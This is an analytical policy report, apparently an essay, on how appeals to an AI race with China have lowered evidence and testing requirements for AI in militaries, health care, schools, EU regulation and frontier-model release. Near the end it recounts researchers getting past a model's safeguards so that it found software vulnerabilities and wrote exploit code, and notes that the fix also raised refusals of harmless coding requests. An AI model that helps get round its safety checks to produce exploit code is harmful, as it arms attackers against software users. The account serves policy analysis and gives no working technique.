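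Districts that look for a quick summary of the research may be misled. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of 39 meta-analyses, which are studies that pool the results of many others. All 39 had reached positive conclusions about AI in education, but the audit found serious flaws in the research that peer reviewers had missed. One scholar told Barshay that "anybody can sort of say that they have evidence for anything". That is a particular problem for the fourth tier, where a vendor chooses which research to cite.

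### South Korea's AI textbooks

South Korea's government set a date for AI textbooks before anyone had written them. In 2023, under President Yoon Suk Yeol, it announced that software able to assess each pupil and adjust the lessons would reach classrooms in March 2025. The country had set out to become "a global leader in digital education", according to Breeze in Busan's *South Korea Reverses AI Textbook Policy After Public and Legal Pushback* (2025). Officials also promised every pupil individual help and hoped that families would spend less on private tutors, and neither of these reasons depended on competition with other countries.

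Unlike the United States, South Korea approves textbooks nationally, so it had a standard of evidence to apply to AI textbooks. The government changed the definition of a textbook to include AI software, then reviewed the AI textbooks quickly. Kang Kyung-sook, an opposition lawmaker, later said that a printed textbook takes 18 months to develop, nine to review and six to prepare for classrooms, while the AI textbooks were given 12, three and three. Reviewers checked their content and technology, but publishers didn't have to show that pupils learned more from them. Breeze in Busan lists a pilot in the spring of 2024, but the ministry didn't approve the first 76 textbooks until that November, so the pilot can't have tested the finished versions.

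To prepare, the government budgeted 533.3 billion won (about $385 million) in 2023 for development, training and infrastructure, according to Breeze in Busan. It also planned to spend $760 million on three years of teacher training, according to the World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea* (2025). These figures may overlap, so adding them up would be misleading. The government also promised a device for every pupil and better school networks, according to the World Bank's *Teachers are leading an AI revolution in Korean classrooms*. The publishers put their own investment at about 800 billion won, a figure Financial News (2025) also gave.

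Before lessons with the AI textbooks began, the ministry responded to objections by dropping those for Korean and home economics and postponing those for science and social studies until 2027. In December 2024 the National Assembly voted to take away their status as textbooks, but the acting president vetoed the bill. The ministry then let schools choose whether to use the textbooks.

The textbooks arrived on schedule in March 2025 for English, math and computing in selected primary, middle and high school grades. Only about 30% of schools adopted them that semester, according to Asia Business Daily's *'AI Digital Textbook Prevention Act' Proposed*. Teachers reported technical faults and extra work.

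Yoon had by then lost office. On August 4, after a single semester, the National Assembly limited the legal definition of textbooks to printed books and e-books, expressly excluding "learning support software using intelligent information technology", as The Korea Herald reported in *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks* (2025). Schools could still use the software, but without government funding. Asia Business Daily, in *AI Textbooks Downgraded to 'Materials'*, expected use to fall to 2% or 3%. Use fell less than that, but about half of the schools had given up the textbooks by the autumn.

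Critics said the reversal wasted large investments and weakened the country's long-term ambitions in AI, according to *Why halting South Korea's AI textbook project matters* (Yoo, 2025). The argument for rushing the textbooks into schools was now being used to keep them there. But neither side had good evidence about whether students learned from them. The government hadn't collected any before the launch, and one troubled semester was too little to show that the textbooks had failed to teach.

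A trial would have been easy to arrange. More than 4,000 schools volunteered, and the ministry could have chosen half of them by lottery to start in March and the rest to start a semester later, a delay of about six months. Comparing the two groups would have shown whether pupils gained anything, and faults would have affected half as many children. Instead, the rush set South Korea back far more than six months in the adoption race, because it turned teachers, parents and lawmakers against the whole project.

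### Estonia's evaluation

Estonia moved almost as fast but planned from the start to study the results. Its AI Leap program, announced in February 2025, began that September with older pupils, about 20,000 of them in the 10th and 11th grades. Its backers also spoke of national competitiveness. The program trained teachers before giving pupils access to a version of ChatGPT meant for education. Researchers at the University of Tartu are working with Stanford and OpenAI to track the pupils' learning.

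Estonia differs from South Korea in its monitoring after the rollout, since neither country demanded proof of learning beforehand. One weakness of the Estonian research is that OpenAI, which supplies the chatbot, takes part in it. Another is that the program covers nearly a whole age group, so there is no similar group of pupils without the chatbot. If heavy users do better, that may be because more motivated pupils use it more. A staggered start would have solved this problem in both countries. Even so, the researchers should be able to find out whether pupils are using the chatbot to learn or to avoid work, which South Korea's government had no good way of knowing.

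### New York and Los Angeles

The two largest American school districts blocked ChatGPT within weeks of its release in late 2022 and then eased the restrictions during 2023, according to *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). New York's chancellor at the time argued that pupils would need to understand AI at work. On September 2, 2026, both districts restricted AI again.

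For one school year, New York City banned generative AI for pupils through the eighth grade, a group of nearly 600,000 children. Officials are disabling AI features in 38 programs that schools already use, Chalkbeat reported in *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026). Pupils with disabilities and those learning English can keep the tools they need. In high schools, up to 50,000 pupils may use five approved tools in supervised pilots, and all pupils, including those outside the pilots, take two 45-minute lessons about AI.

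The Los Angeles school district blocked generative AI on its devices for all of its roughly 378,000 pupils while a committee works on a longer-term policy. Before the block, pupils aged 13 and over could use approved tools after a lesson on digital citizenship, according to K-12 Dive, a trade news site. The decision surprised even school board members, and pupils can still do homework with AI on their own phones, as Dale (2026) notes in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*.

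New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, justified the ban partly by saying he had "yet to see a study" showing that AI benefits elementary or middle school pupils, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit. That is close to the truth. The trial in Sierra Leone covered pupils of those ages, but Google ran it. Two American studies in the Stanford review found that sixth graders who used a reading and writing program called Coursemojo scored higher on state tests, but neither study assigned pupils at random.

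In principle, the ban puts the burden of proof on companies. New York plans to review every classroom tool for its effect on learning, among other things, according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). But the city hasn't said how much evidence would be enough, so companies don't yet have a standard to meet. Campaigners who support the ban complain that the ban lacks metrics for judging tools.

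The ban also still allows teachers to plan lessons with AI, a use that needs testing. In another Turkish trial, 193 teachers could use a chatbot for a semester, and they used it mostly to produce teaching materials. Their 2,816 pupils became less motivated. Average exam scores didn't change, but scores fell among pupils of the weaker teachers.

Waiting a year is useful only if the city learns something in that time, and New York's pilots are large enough for that. If each of the five tools reached 10,000 pupils, and as many similar pupils went without it, the city could reliably detect a gain of about 0.1 standard deviations, even after allowing for classmates' tendency to score alike. That is well under half the gain in Sierra Leone. But high schools apply to take part, and the most enthusiastic ones probably will, which would skew the comparison. A lottery among interested classes would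 fix that at little cost. The city promises only a "limited evaluation plan", and its advisers are to report in April 2027, before the school year ends.

Los Angeles has no pilots, so it will have to rely on what other places learn, as European doctors relied on American stent trials.

Opponents say the restrictions will leave pupils behind. Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs the education nonprofit Digital Promise, called New York's policy a "knee-jerk reaction". He argued that richer children will learn to use AI at home while "the poor kids in New York City will be the ones who will suffer" (Klein, 2026, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use*). Alpha School, a private network where AI software teaches the academic subjects in two hours a day, charges close to $65,000 a year at its Manhattan campus.

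Brizard's argument compares children in the same city, so it doesn't depend on a foreign rival. It is a strong argument for teaching all pupils about AI, but a weaker one for giving them AI to learn with, because poorer children fall behind only if the tools help those who have them. If unsupervised chatbots have the same effect on richer children as they had in Türkiye, the children without them may learn more. The Stanford reviewers found little evidence on whether AI narrows or widens the gap between rich and poor.

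Others do appeal to rivalry. Julie Samuels, who heads the industry group Tech:NYC, welcomed the city's caution but wanted high school pupils to have more access to AI career tools. She linked this access to the city's economic future and its lead over the Bay Area in tech jobs. In a Washington Times opinion piece in June, before the two cities acted, Lilla Nora Kiss of the National Association of Scholars argued that American doubts about AI helped China, whose schools were expanding AI education. She did not mention that China also restricts what its youngest pupils may do with AI. Her argument supports more lessons about AI, which New York has just made compulsory in its high schools, but it gives no reason to think that young children need chatbots.

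## How much of the change the framing explains

The competitiveness framing and weaker evidence requirements can each appear without the other. New York City restricted AI in its schools despite warnings about China, and Utah did not mention China when it let software renew prescriptions. Where the two appear together, the framing may have caused officials to weaken the requirements, or they may have wanted to do so anyway and found the framing useful. Lobbying, a general dislike of regulation, budget cuts, badly written rules and real emergencies can also weaken the requirements.

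### What would count as evidence

The competitiveness framing can't be the origin of the low evidence requirements in American health care and schools, because they are older than the worries about Chinese AI. Timing is less informative about recent changes. Talk of an AI race accompanied both Biden's stricter rule for federal agencies and Trump's looser one, so it can't explain on its own why the looser rule followed the stricter one.

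The reasons officials give in the deciding document are also evidence, but a mention of China is weak evidence, because if it wins support, officials will include it whatever their real motive. It is more informative when officials could easily have cited an AI race but didn't, as when Hegseth argued for cutting the Pentagon's test office and HHS argued for ending disclosure rules for health-record tools. By contrast, most of the argument in Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum depends on the race.

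When OMB revised its 2024 rule, it kept the testing and dropped the measurement of demographic disparities. If its only aim had been to compete with China, it would probably have dropped the slowest steps. Its choice fits the Trump administration's opposition to policies aimed at group disparities much better than it fits that aim.

The best evidence comes from similar decisions made without the framing. On January 31, 2025, Trump told agencies to identify at least ten existing rules for repeal whenever they proposed a new one, whatever the subject. An administration with that policy would probably have loosened some AI rules even if no other country had AI. The opposite case is HHS's plan for drug trials, where the framing was explicit but most of the proposed cuts were to paperwork rather than evidence requirements.

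The framing therefore probably explains much of the Pentagon's 30-day target and its campaign against "blockers", some of OMB's revision, and little of what happened in American health care and schools. It may also keep some rules from being proposed at all. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that a race makes each major power wary of binding limits, in case they restrain it more than its rival. This effect is much harder to detect, because a rule that was never proposed leaves no date or document to examine.

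### The three sectors compared

| | Military procurement | Health care | Schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version of the framing | A rival could win a future war | America could lose its lead in medical innovation | Children could be unprepared for an AI economy |
| How the bar moved | Fewer independent testers, short deadlines, a board that can waive rules | Narrower FDA review; a state waiver in Utah | Officials promoted AI where little proof was required; some districts later banned it |
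| Who bears the harm | Troops and civilians | Patients | Pupils |
| How soon failure shows | Quickly in combat, which may be years away | Often never, because nobody notices a missed diagnosis | After months or years, since practice marks can hide it |
| Who could resist | Congress, auditors, the remaining testers | Doctors, licensing boards, courts | Parents, teachers, elected officials |

The military has both the most serious version of the framing and the largest changes to testing, as one would expect if the framing reduces the evidence required. But the military also has a chain of command. A defense secretary can set a deadline for a whole department, while no federal official can order 13,000 school districts to buy a chatbot. Three sectors that differ in several ways are too few to show how much each difference contributed.

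Resistance seems to depend more on who can see the harm than on how weak the race argument is. Parents and teachers watched children use AI every day, and elected politicians in South Korea and New York responded to them. In health care and the military, where outsiders see less, objections came mainly from people whose job is to check, such as auditors and licensing boards. If this pattern is real, the race argument will succeed most easily where failures are hard to notice. Testing before deployment is also most valuable there, because monitoring is likely to miss those failures.

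### Europe's delay

The European Union offers a different comparison because one law, the AI Act of 2024, covers two of the sectors and leaves out the third. The Act treats some educational software as high-risk, including programs that decide admissions, evaluate pupils' learning or monitor exams for cheating. It also treats AI in medical devices as high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment. It excludes systems used only for military purposes, largely because the EU's treaties leave national security to member states.

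Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must assess its risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works, and show that it is accurate and robust enough for its purpose. Providers of educational software check their own compliance, while an outside body generally assesses medical devices.

These duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026, for education and other listed uses. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which officials call the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and delayed them. It moved the date to December 2, 2027, for a group of uses that also includes hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review. For AI in medical devices and other regulated products, it moved the date by a year, to August 2, 2028. The European Parliament had approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions,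 according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

### The case from competitiveness

In September 2024, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness that became the main reference for this argument. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026), quotes his warning that too much regulation could put European companies at a disadvantage "compared to other blocs". In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Siemens and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a "two-year clock-stop" on the AI Act, according to Euronews (2025).

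In a speech that September, published as *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (2025), Draghi backed a pause in the high-risk stage "until we better understand the drawbacks". He complained that Europe acted too slowly and that competitors in the United States and China were "far less constrained". He also said that enforcement should rest on "ex post assessment", which would shift proof from before use to after it, when AI would be judged by its demonstrated risks.

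Draghi's evidence shows that Europe is behind, but not that the high-risk rules are the cause. He said that American developers had produced 40 large foundation models the previous year, Chinese developers 15 and European ones three. The Act had entered into force only in August of that year, and the high-risk duties hadn't begun. Companies may have held back in anticipation, but Draghi also blamed scarce funding, data protection law and gas prices nearly four times as high as America's. Pausing the rules is also a poor way to learn about their drawbacks, since nobody has to apply them in the meantime.

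The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) presented the digital package that included the delay to high-risk AI rules as a chance for European companies to "grow and lead in technology". When member states gave final approval, the Cypriot minister Marilena Raouna called it a step "towards a more competitive European Union", in a statement reproduced in the EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Reuters' *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027* (2025) describes the proposal as partly an attempt to head off criticism from Big Tech, which competes with those European companies.

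### The case from late standards

In the law that postponed the rules, lawmakers gave a different reason for the delay. The AI Act relies on technical standards to turn general duties, such as adequate accuracy, into requirements a company can test. Those standards were late, and so were many of the national authorities that would oversee the rules. Lawmakers attributed the new dates entirely to these problems. The postponing law's introductory text mentions competitiveness where it asks for standards that combine the AI Act's requirements with those of older product laws, but not where it justifies the delay.

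Missing standards would be a reason for delay even if Europe had no competitors, because a company that makes exam-marking software, for example, would struggle to prove that it met a standard nobody had written. *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), from the technology lobby group DIGITALEUROPE, also gives missing standards and guidance as reasons for a delay. But lawmakers could have published temporary guidance or delayed enforcement only for duties that lacked a standard, so late standards don't fully explain why they chose a general delay.

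The Commission's original proposal fitted this reason closely. According to Niestadt, the duties would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other tools were ready (12 months for AI in regulated products). December 2027 and August 2028 were only the latest possible dates. Lawmakers then dropped the link to readiness and made those dates fixed, as the technology industry group CCIA Europe had proposed. Fixed dates help companies plan, but the duties will now start no earlier even if the standards are ready in good time, and late standards can't justify a delay that continues after they are ready.

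Two earlier European decisions suggest that either concern about competitiveness or a lack of readiness could have caused a delay on its own. In 2025 the EU postponed sustainability reporting for many companies by two years, mainly to help competitiveness, although it had already adopted the reporting standards. In 2023 it gave makers of older medical devices several more years to meet its stricter rules, mainly because there were too few bodies to assess the devices and hospitals might have run short. Both reasons applied to the AI Act, so some delay was likely in 2026 even without Draghi's report, though the report and the campaign around it probably made the delay longer and more general.

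The ten simplification packages that the Commission has put forward since February 2025 support this reading. Their subjects include agriculture, chemicals, food safety and cars, so the Commission was applying a general competitiveness policy to AI. Lawmakers did not give a separate competitive reason for each high-risk use. Educational software got the longer delay, 16 months rather than 12, but the new law's stated reason for the two dates is the gap that already existed between the original ones.

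The Commission also had little evidence about what Europe would gain. It estimated that the new dates would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million in administrative costs, at most about 0.001% of the EU's yearly output. Supporters can reply that the larger gains would come from investment and faster adoption. An impact assessment might have estimated those gains, but the Commission didn't do one, because it considered the amendments "technical in nature". Niestadt notes that some stakeholders disagreed.

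### What the delay changes

The delay matters more for schools than for hospitals. Medical devices that use AI must still meet the EU's device law, which requires clinical evidence, while no comparable law requires proof that educational software works. But a European doctors' association has warned that planned revisions to the device law could stop the AI Act's protections from applying to medical AI.

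For some products, the exemption could outlast the delay. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the duties apply can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. An exam-marking program first sold to a private school in November 2027 could still be on sale in 2032 without the required proof. The 2024 Act gave systems intended for public authorities a final deadline of August 2030, so products for state schools could use the exemption only until then. Software companies also update their products often, and a large enough update would end the exemption.

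The same law raised some requirements. It bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, and systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent unless the provider has reasonable safeguards against this. Lawmakers also rejected a Commission proposal that would have let companies skip registration when they decide that a system on the high-risk list isn't high-risk. They shortened the registration form instead. Registration keeps a public record of the kind of self-classification that American agencies have used to avoid evidence requirements, although companies still make the decision themselves.

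Some supporters of lighter rules were disappointed. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". The Act's requirements do remain largely intact. The Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), unless lawmakers delay it again.

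### What the public wants

Americans care about leading in AI, but how much depends on the survey question. In a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 people, 72% rated American leadership at least 6 on a scale from 0, "unimportant", to 10, "critical to U.S. national interest". RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) calls this a "resounding yes" to the idea of a must-win contest. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a less emphatic result from a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults: 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too important or not at all. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose the top two answers (54% to 34%).

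In the Pew Research Center survey, 36% of Americans thought China was ahead, 12% thought the United States was, and a third weren't sure. If believing that the country was behind were enough to make people want fewer safeguards, one would expect wide support for dropping them.

Pollsters who ask about the trade-off directly find the opposite. In April 2026 the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose, and most preferred stricter AI rules even if that meant "potentially ceding the lead in AI to China". *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that more Republicans favored regulation than opposed it on the same question. A year earlier, most of the firm's respondents had also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress. Voters can want both safety and the lead, and most put safety first when they have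 to choose. But the question described the loss only as a possibility, and "stricter rules" could mean anything from a label to a two-year trial.

Wording is a bigger problem in some other polls. In 2024, TIME reported that 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible. The question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which few people would oppose. The AI Policy Institute, which conducted the poll of 1,040 people, campaigns for caution. A creative-industry coalition commissioned a March 2026 survey that found guardrails more popular than leading China (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*).

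In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) inferred whether people value safety from their choices instead of asking them outright. In December 2025, they showed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied randomly in whether they aimed at innovation or safety, whether government or companies would be in charge, and whether they were national or international. People chose safety proposals more often than innovation proposals by 12 percentage points, about four times the gap for either of the other features.

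The preference for safety was as strong for AI in warfare as in workplaces and policing, which is evidence against the idea that people accept less caution where the race argument is most serious. The preference was weakest in China and India, and in China it wasn't statistically significant. However, the experiment didn't mention a rival's progress, so it measures what people want before they hear the race argument.

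### Does hearing about a rival change minds?

Measuring the framing's effect requires presenting the argument to some people and not to others. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's 2019 report on American attitudes to AI, describes an early attempt to do this with 2,000 adults. Some read a short article in which a National Security Council official argued for investing heavily to stay ahead of China. Others read an article saying that an arms race could raise the risk of catastrophic war, quoting either Elon Musk or the physicist Stephen Hawking. A control group read no article.

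All participants then rated two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI so that it "doesn't fall behind China's", even at the risk of worsening the arms race. The second was that it should cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. People weakly agreed with both. The official's argument made little difference. The version with Musk's warning reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, but the version with Hawking's had no clear effect, so the reduction may be partly due to the messenger or to chance.

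The experiment probably understates the framing's effect. Everyone, including the control group, first read that "leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning" between the two countries, so the experiment measured only the additional effect of the official's article.

News of a rival's autonomous weapons has had a clearer effect. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, published two survey experiments on this in 2016. Americans became significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. They also became more willing to use them if this would protect American troops.

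A larger recent survey is consistent with this but can't show cause and effect. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 about six military uses of AI, from decision support to weapons that kill without human control. Europeans who distrusted Russia were more supportive. Unexpectedly, people who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive, perhaps because they thought their country needed it for protection. The strongest predictor of support was a belief that AI is beneficial, ahead of hawkish views on foreign policy. Weapons that kill without human control had the least support in every country.

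People may want a weapon because a rival has one and still want it tested. None of these studies measured whether people would accept fewer trials, or a higher chance of failure, to have it sooner. In a better experiment, all participants would get the same description of a weapon, a random half would also be told that a rival is about to field something similar, and everyone would say how many months of testing the military should complete before deploying it.

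### Officials are a different audience

The race argument can reduce the evidence required before AI is deployed without persuading the public, because officials made most of the American changes without a vote. Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, told Transformer that it was an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". That is one observer's impression, and the Senate's attempt to write testing rules for autonomous weapons into law is a counterexample. But senators adopted industry's claims about China in hearings, which suggests that she is at least partly right.

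Similarly, Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job preferred safety to innovation, but less strongly than others did. Most of these people aren't officials, so the finding is only weak evidence of what officials prefer. Researchers could study officials directly by giving procurement staff the same file on an AI system, adding a page about China's progress to half of the copies, and comparing how much testing each group required.

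## Testing frontier models before release

Decisions about frontier models are a partial substitute for that experiment, which nobody has run. In 2024 and 2026, opponents of a testing plan made the race argument to an official who was about to approve or reject it. The texts of both plans and the reasons the officials gave are public.

### California's SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required a developer to assess, before release, whether its model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. The developer would also have had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat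 them, and hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

The bill set no waiting period, and no official had to approve a release. Developers would have run the tests themselves and sent the attorney general a statement of compliance within 30 days after release. Most of the delay would have been time a careful developer needed for testing anyway. But the same duties would have applied before a developer used the model internally for anything except training or evaluating it. That would have covered using it to help build the next model, so the bill could have slowed the race to build the strongest AI more than a rule requiring tests only before public release.

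The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer. Most of the objections Fortune (2024) collected did not depend on China. Opponents found the bill's language vague, feared liability for what customers did with their models, and expected it to hurt startups and open-source developers.

The investor Vinod Khosla relied much more heavily on the argument about China. In Khosla Ventures' *How a California bill could have national implications*, he compared the danger of more advanced AI in China's hands with "the small probabilities of sentient AI". That comparison overlooked the bill's main targets, weapons and cyberattacks, which don't require sentient AI. Khosla didn't oppose testing, but he wanted the federal government to lead, and cited an agreement that gave the US AI Safety Institute,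 now CAISI, access to OpenAI's major new models.

OpenAI (2024) made a similar argument in a letter opposing the bill, saying that a clear federal framework would help the United States keep its advantage over China, while state laws would create a patchwork and might drive companies out of California. The dispute was over who should decide how much evidence to require, but it also affected how much would be required, because California was about to pass a binding rule and much of the federal testing that OpenAI praised was voluntary. OpenAI also cited Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked five months later.

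Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, without mentioning China. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, so it would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions and ignore small models that might be just as dangerous. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He may have worried about losing them, but they could have moved to another state as easily as to another country.

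Newsom also said that any rule must rest on "empirical evidence and science". That puts the burden of proof on those who want testing, although testing is one of the main ways to get the evidence. A 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly warned that if AI's abilities jump suddenly, a state that waited for stronger evidence might be unprepared or no longer able to reduce the risk.

### The signing that Trump called off

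The second decision followed Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 of Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. Anthropic limited access to a small group of organizations, most of which maintain important software. Federal officials then spent weeks negotiating an executive order on testing such models, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026).

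The draft executive order reproduced in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 90 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were covered, using a classified test of hacking ability. The draft stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing.

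Trump was due to sign the order on May 21, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. According to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order*, Trump said the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead".

It is rare for a president to give the race argument so plainly as his reason for a decision. But the accounts of that day offer several other explanations:

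- David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, called him to object. Sacks reportedly said that a review could slow innovation and give China an edge, but also that a later government could make it mandatory. The second objection would hold without China.
- Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies build competing models, also called. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they supported the review.
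- Some of the chief executives invited to the ceremony couldn't attend.
- The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies were fighting over who would run the tests.
- An unnamed source told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation", according to Frazier and Rozenshtein.

Sacks had reportedly said earlier that week that he wouldn't oppose the framework, so even his view of the danger from China doesn't explain the timing.

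### From 90 days to 30

Trump signed a nearly identical order 12 days later, on June 2. The differences between the two texts help to show which objections mattered. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable changes. The signed order cut the maximum period of government access from 90 days to 30 and added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the agencies must consult.

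The shorter period would make sense if Trump feared losing time to China. Companies would also want it if they feared losing time to each other, and some in the industry had pushed for 14 days. The added role for the commerce secretary fits the dispute between agencies. The fear of licensing had no visible effect on the text, because the clause ruling it out was already in the draft and stayed the same. If the real problem was the chief executives' absence, the text didn't need to change.

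Trump was also under pressure to sign. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted the order, and more than 60 of Trump's supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had asked him to make testing mandatory. The race argument therefore probably helped shorten the review but didn't stop it.

Even 90 days would have been a weak requirement. As signed, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets a maximum of "up to 30 days", so a participating developer could offer a week. The period ends when the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, which may be well before public release. The order specifies a test of hacking ability but no safety standard that a model must meet. Formally, a company can decline to take part, or release a model that alarmed the testers.

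The national lead would also shrink only slightly, by about a month at most, even if every American developer waited the full 30 days.

*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports criticism of the order from both sides. Senator Bernie Sanders said it did "almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that such open-ended orders can give officials more ways to control AI.

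### "An FDA for AI"

On June 8, Sacks told Fox Business that with "an FDA for AI" the United States "could lose this AI race to China". This is his best-known objection, but he made it six days after Trump signed the order, so it can't have caused the cancellation in May. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had suggested such a licensing system in May, comparing it to the FDA's review of drugs, and Trump's chief of staff had publicly rebuked him. Both versions of the order ruled out such a system.

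The comparison with the FDA is not entirely clear, because the agency requires far more evidence for drugs than for most AI devices. A month of hacking tests is also much shorter than a typical series of drug trials and measures something different. In the same interview, Sacks himself described Mythos as "at the level of a cyber weapon." He said he was open to evidence of a problem but saw very little, which again leaves objectors to provide that evidence.

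Sacks renewed his warning on July 17, after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), he called it "concerning" that a Chinese model had for the first time taken first place on Frontend Code Arena, a ranking of coding ability. A smaller lead makes each month more valuable, but Kimi K3 was still well behind at hacking, the ability the June order directs agencies to measure.

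### The June withdrawal

A week after Trump ordered national security agencies in NSPM-11 to adopt AI faster, his administration forced two of the country's most capable models off the market. Anthropic had released both, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9. They shared the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners.

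On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for everyone.

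The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had gotten the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence. It said it had worked with the American and British governments and others to test the safeguards for thousands of hours before release. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, criticized the lack of any reported expert evaluation.

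The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Access to Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described the change and promised the government more early access to its models and their safeguards.

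Here the government demanded more evidence than before. Passing the tests before release had not been enough, and Anthropic also had to deal with a specific bypass. Rudner's principle gives the government some support, because weak evidence can be enough to justify stopping a product that might do enormous harm. But that justification depends on the stop preventing the harm. Anthropic found that several other models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, so a foreign hacker could have used one of those instead. Anthropic wanted its product back, which gave it an interest in this finding, but others can check it by running the same models.

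The Commerce Department gave no details of its security concern in the letter, so it is hard to say how much the concern involved rivalry with other countries. Export controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners, but criminals who misuse a hacking tool would be a threat even if no other country were competing in AI. The administration was also in a legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts, which led some critics to suspect a grudge. Kahn reports that officials had already treated Anthropic's models more strictly than OpenAI's.

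OpenAI soon faced restrictions too, so a grudge can't be the whole explanation. On June 26 it limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad release on July 8, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Critics now used the race argument against the government. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk consultancy RANE, warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and give Chinese companies a victory, a concern that officials ranked below security for several weeks.

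In May, Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned that without an orderly process, the government would make decisions case by case and might overreach in a crisis. These events seem to fit that warning better than Sacks's fear that a voluntary review would harden into licensing, because Commerce acted only ten days after Trump signed the order, under a separate power and before the voluntary framework existed.

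The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August, but Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unpublished in October. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much evidence a developer needs to satisfy the government, or whether every company has to provide the same amount.

### When a competitor goes first

AI developers have written a version of the race argument into their own safety policies. The rival in these policies is usually another company, which may also be American.

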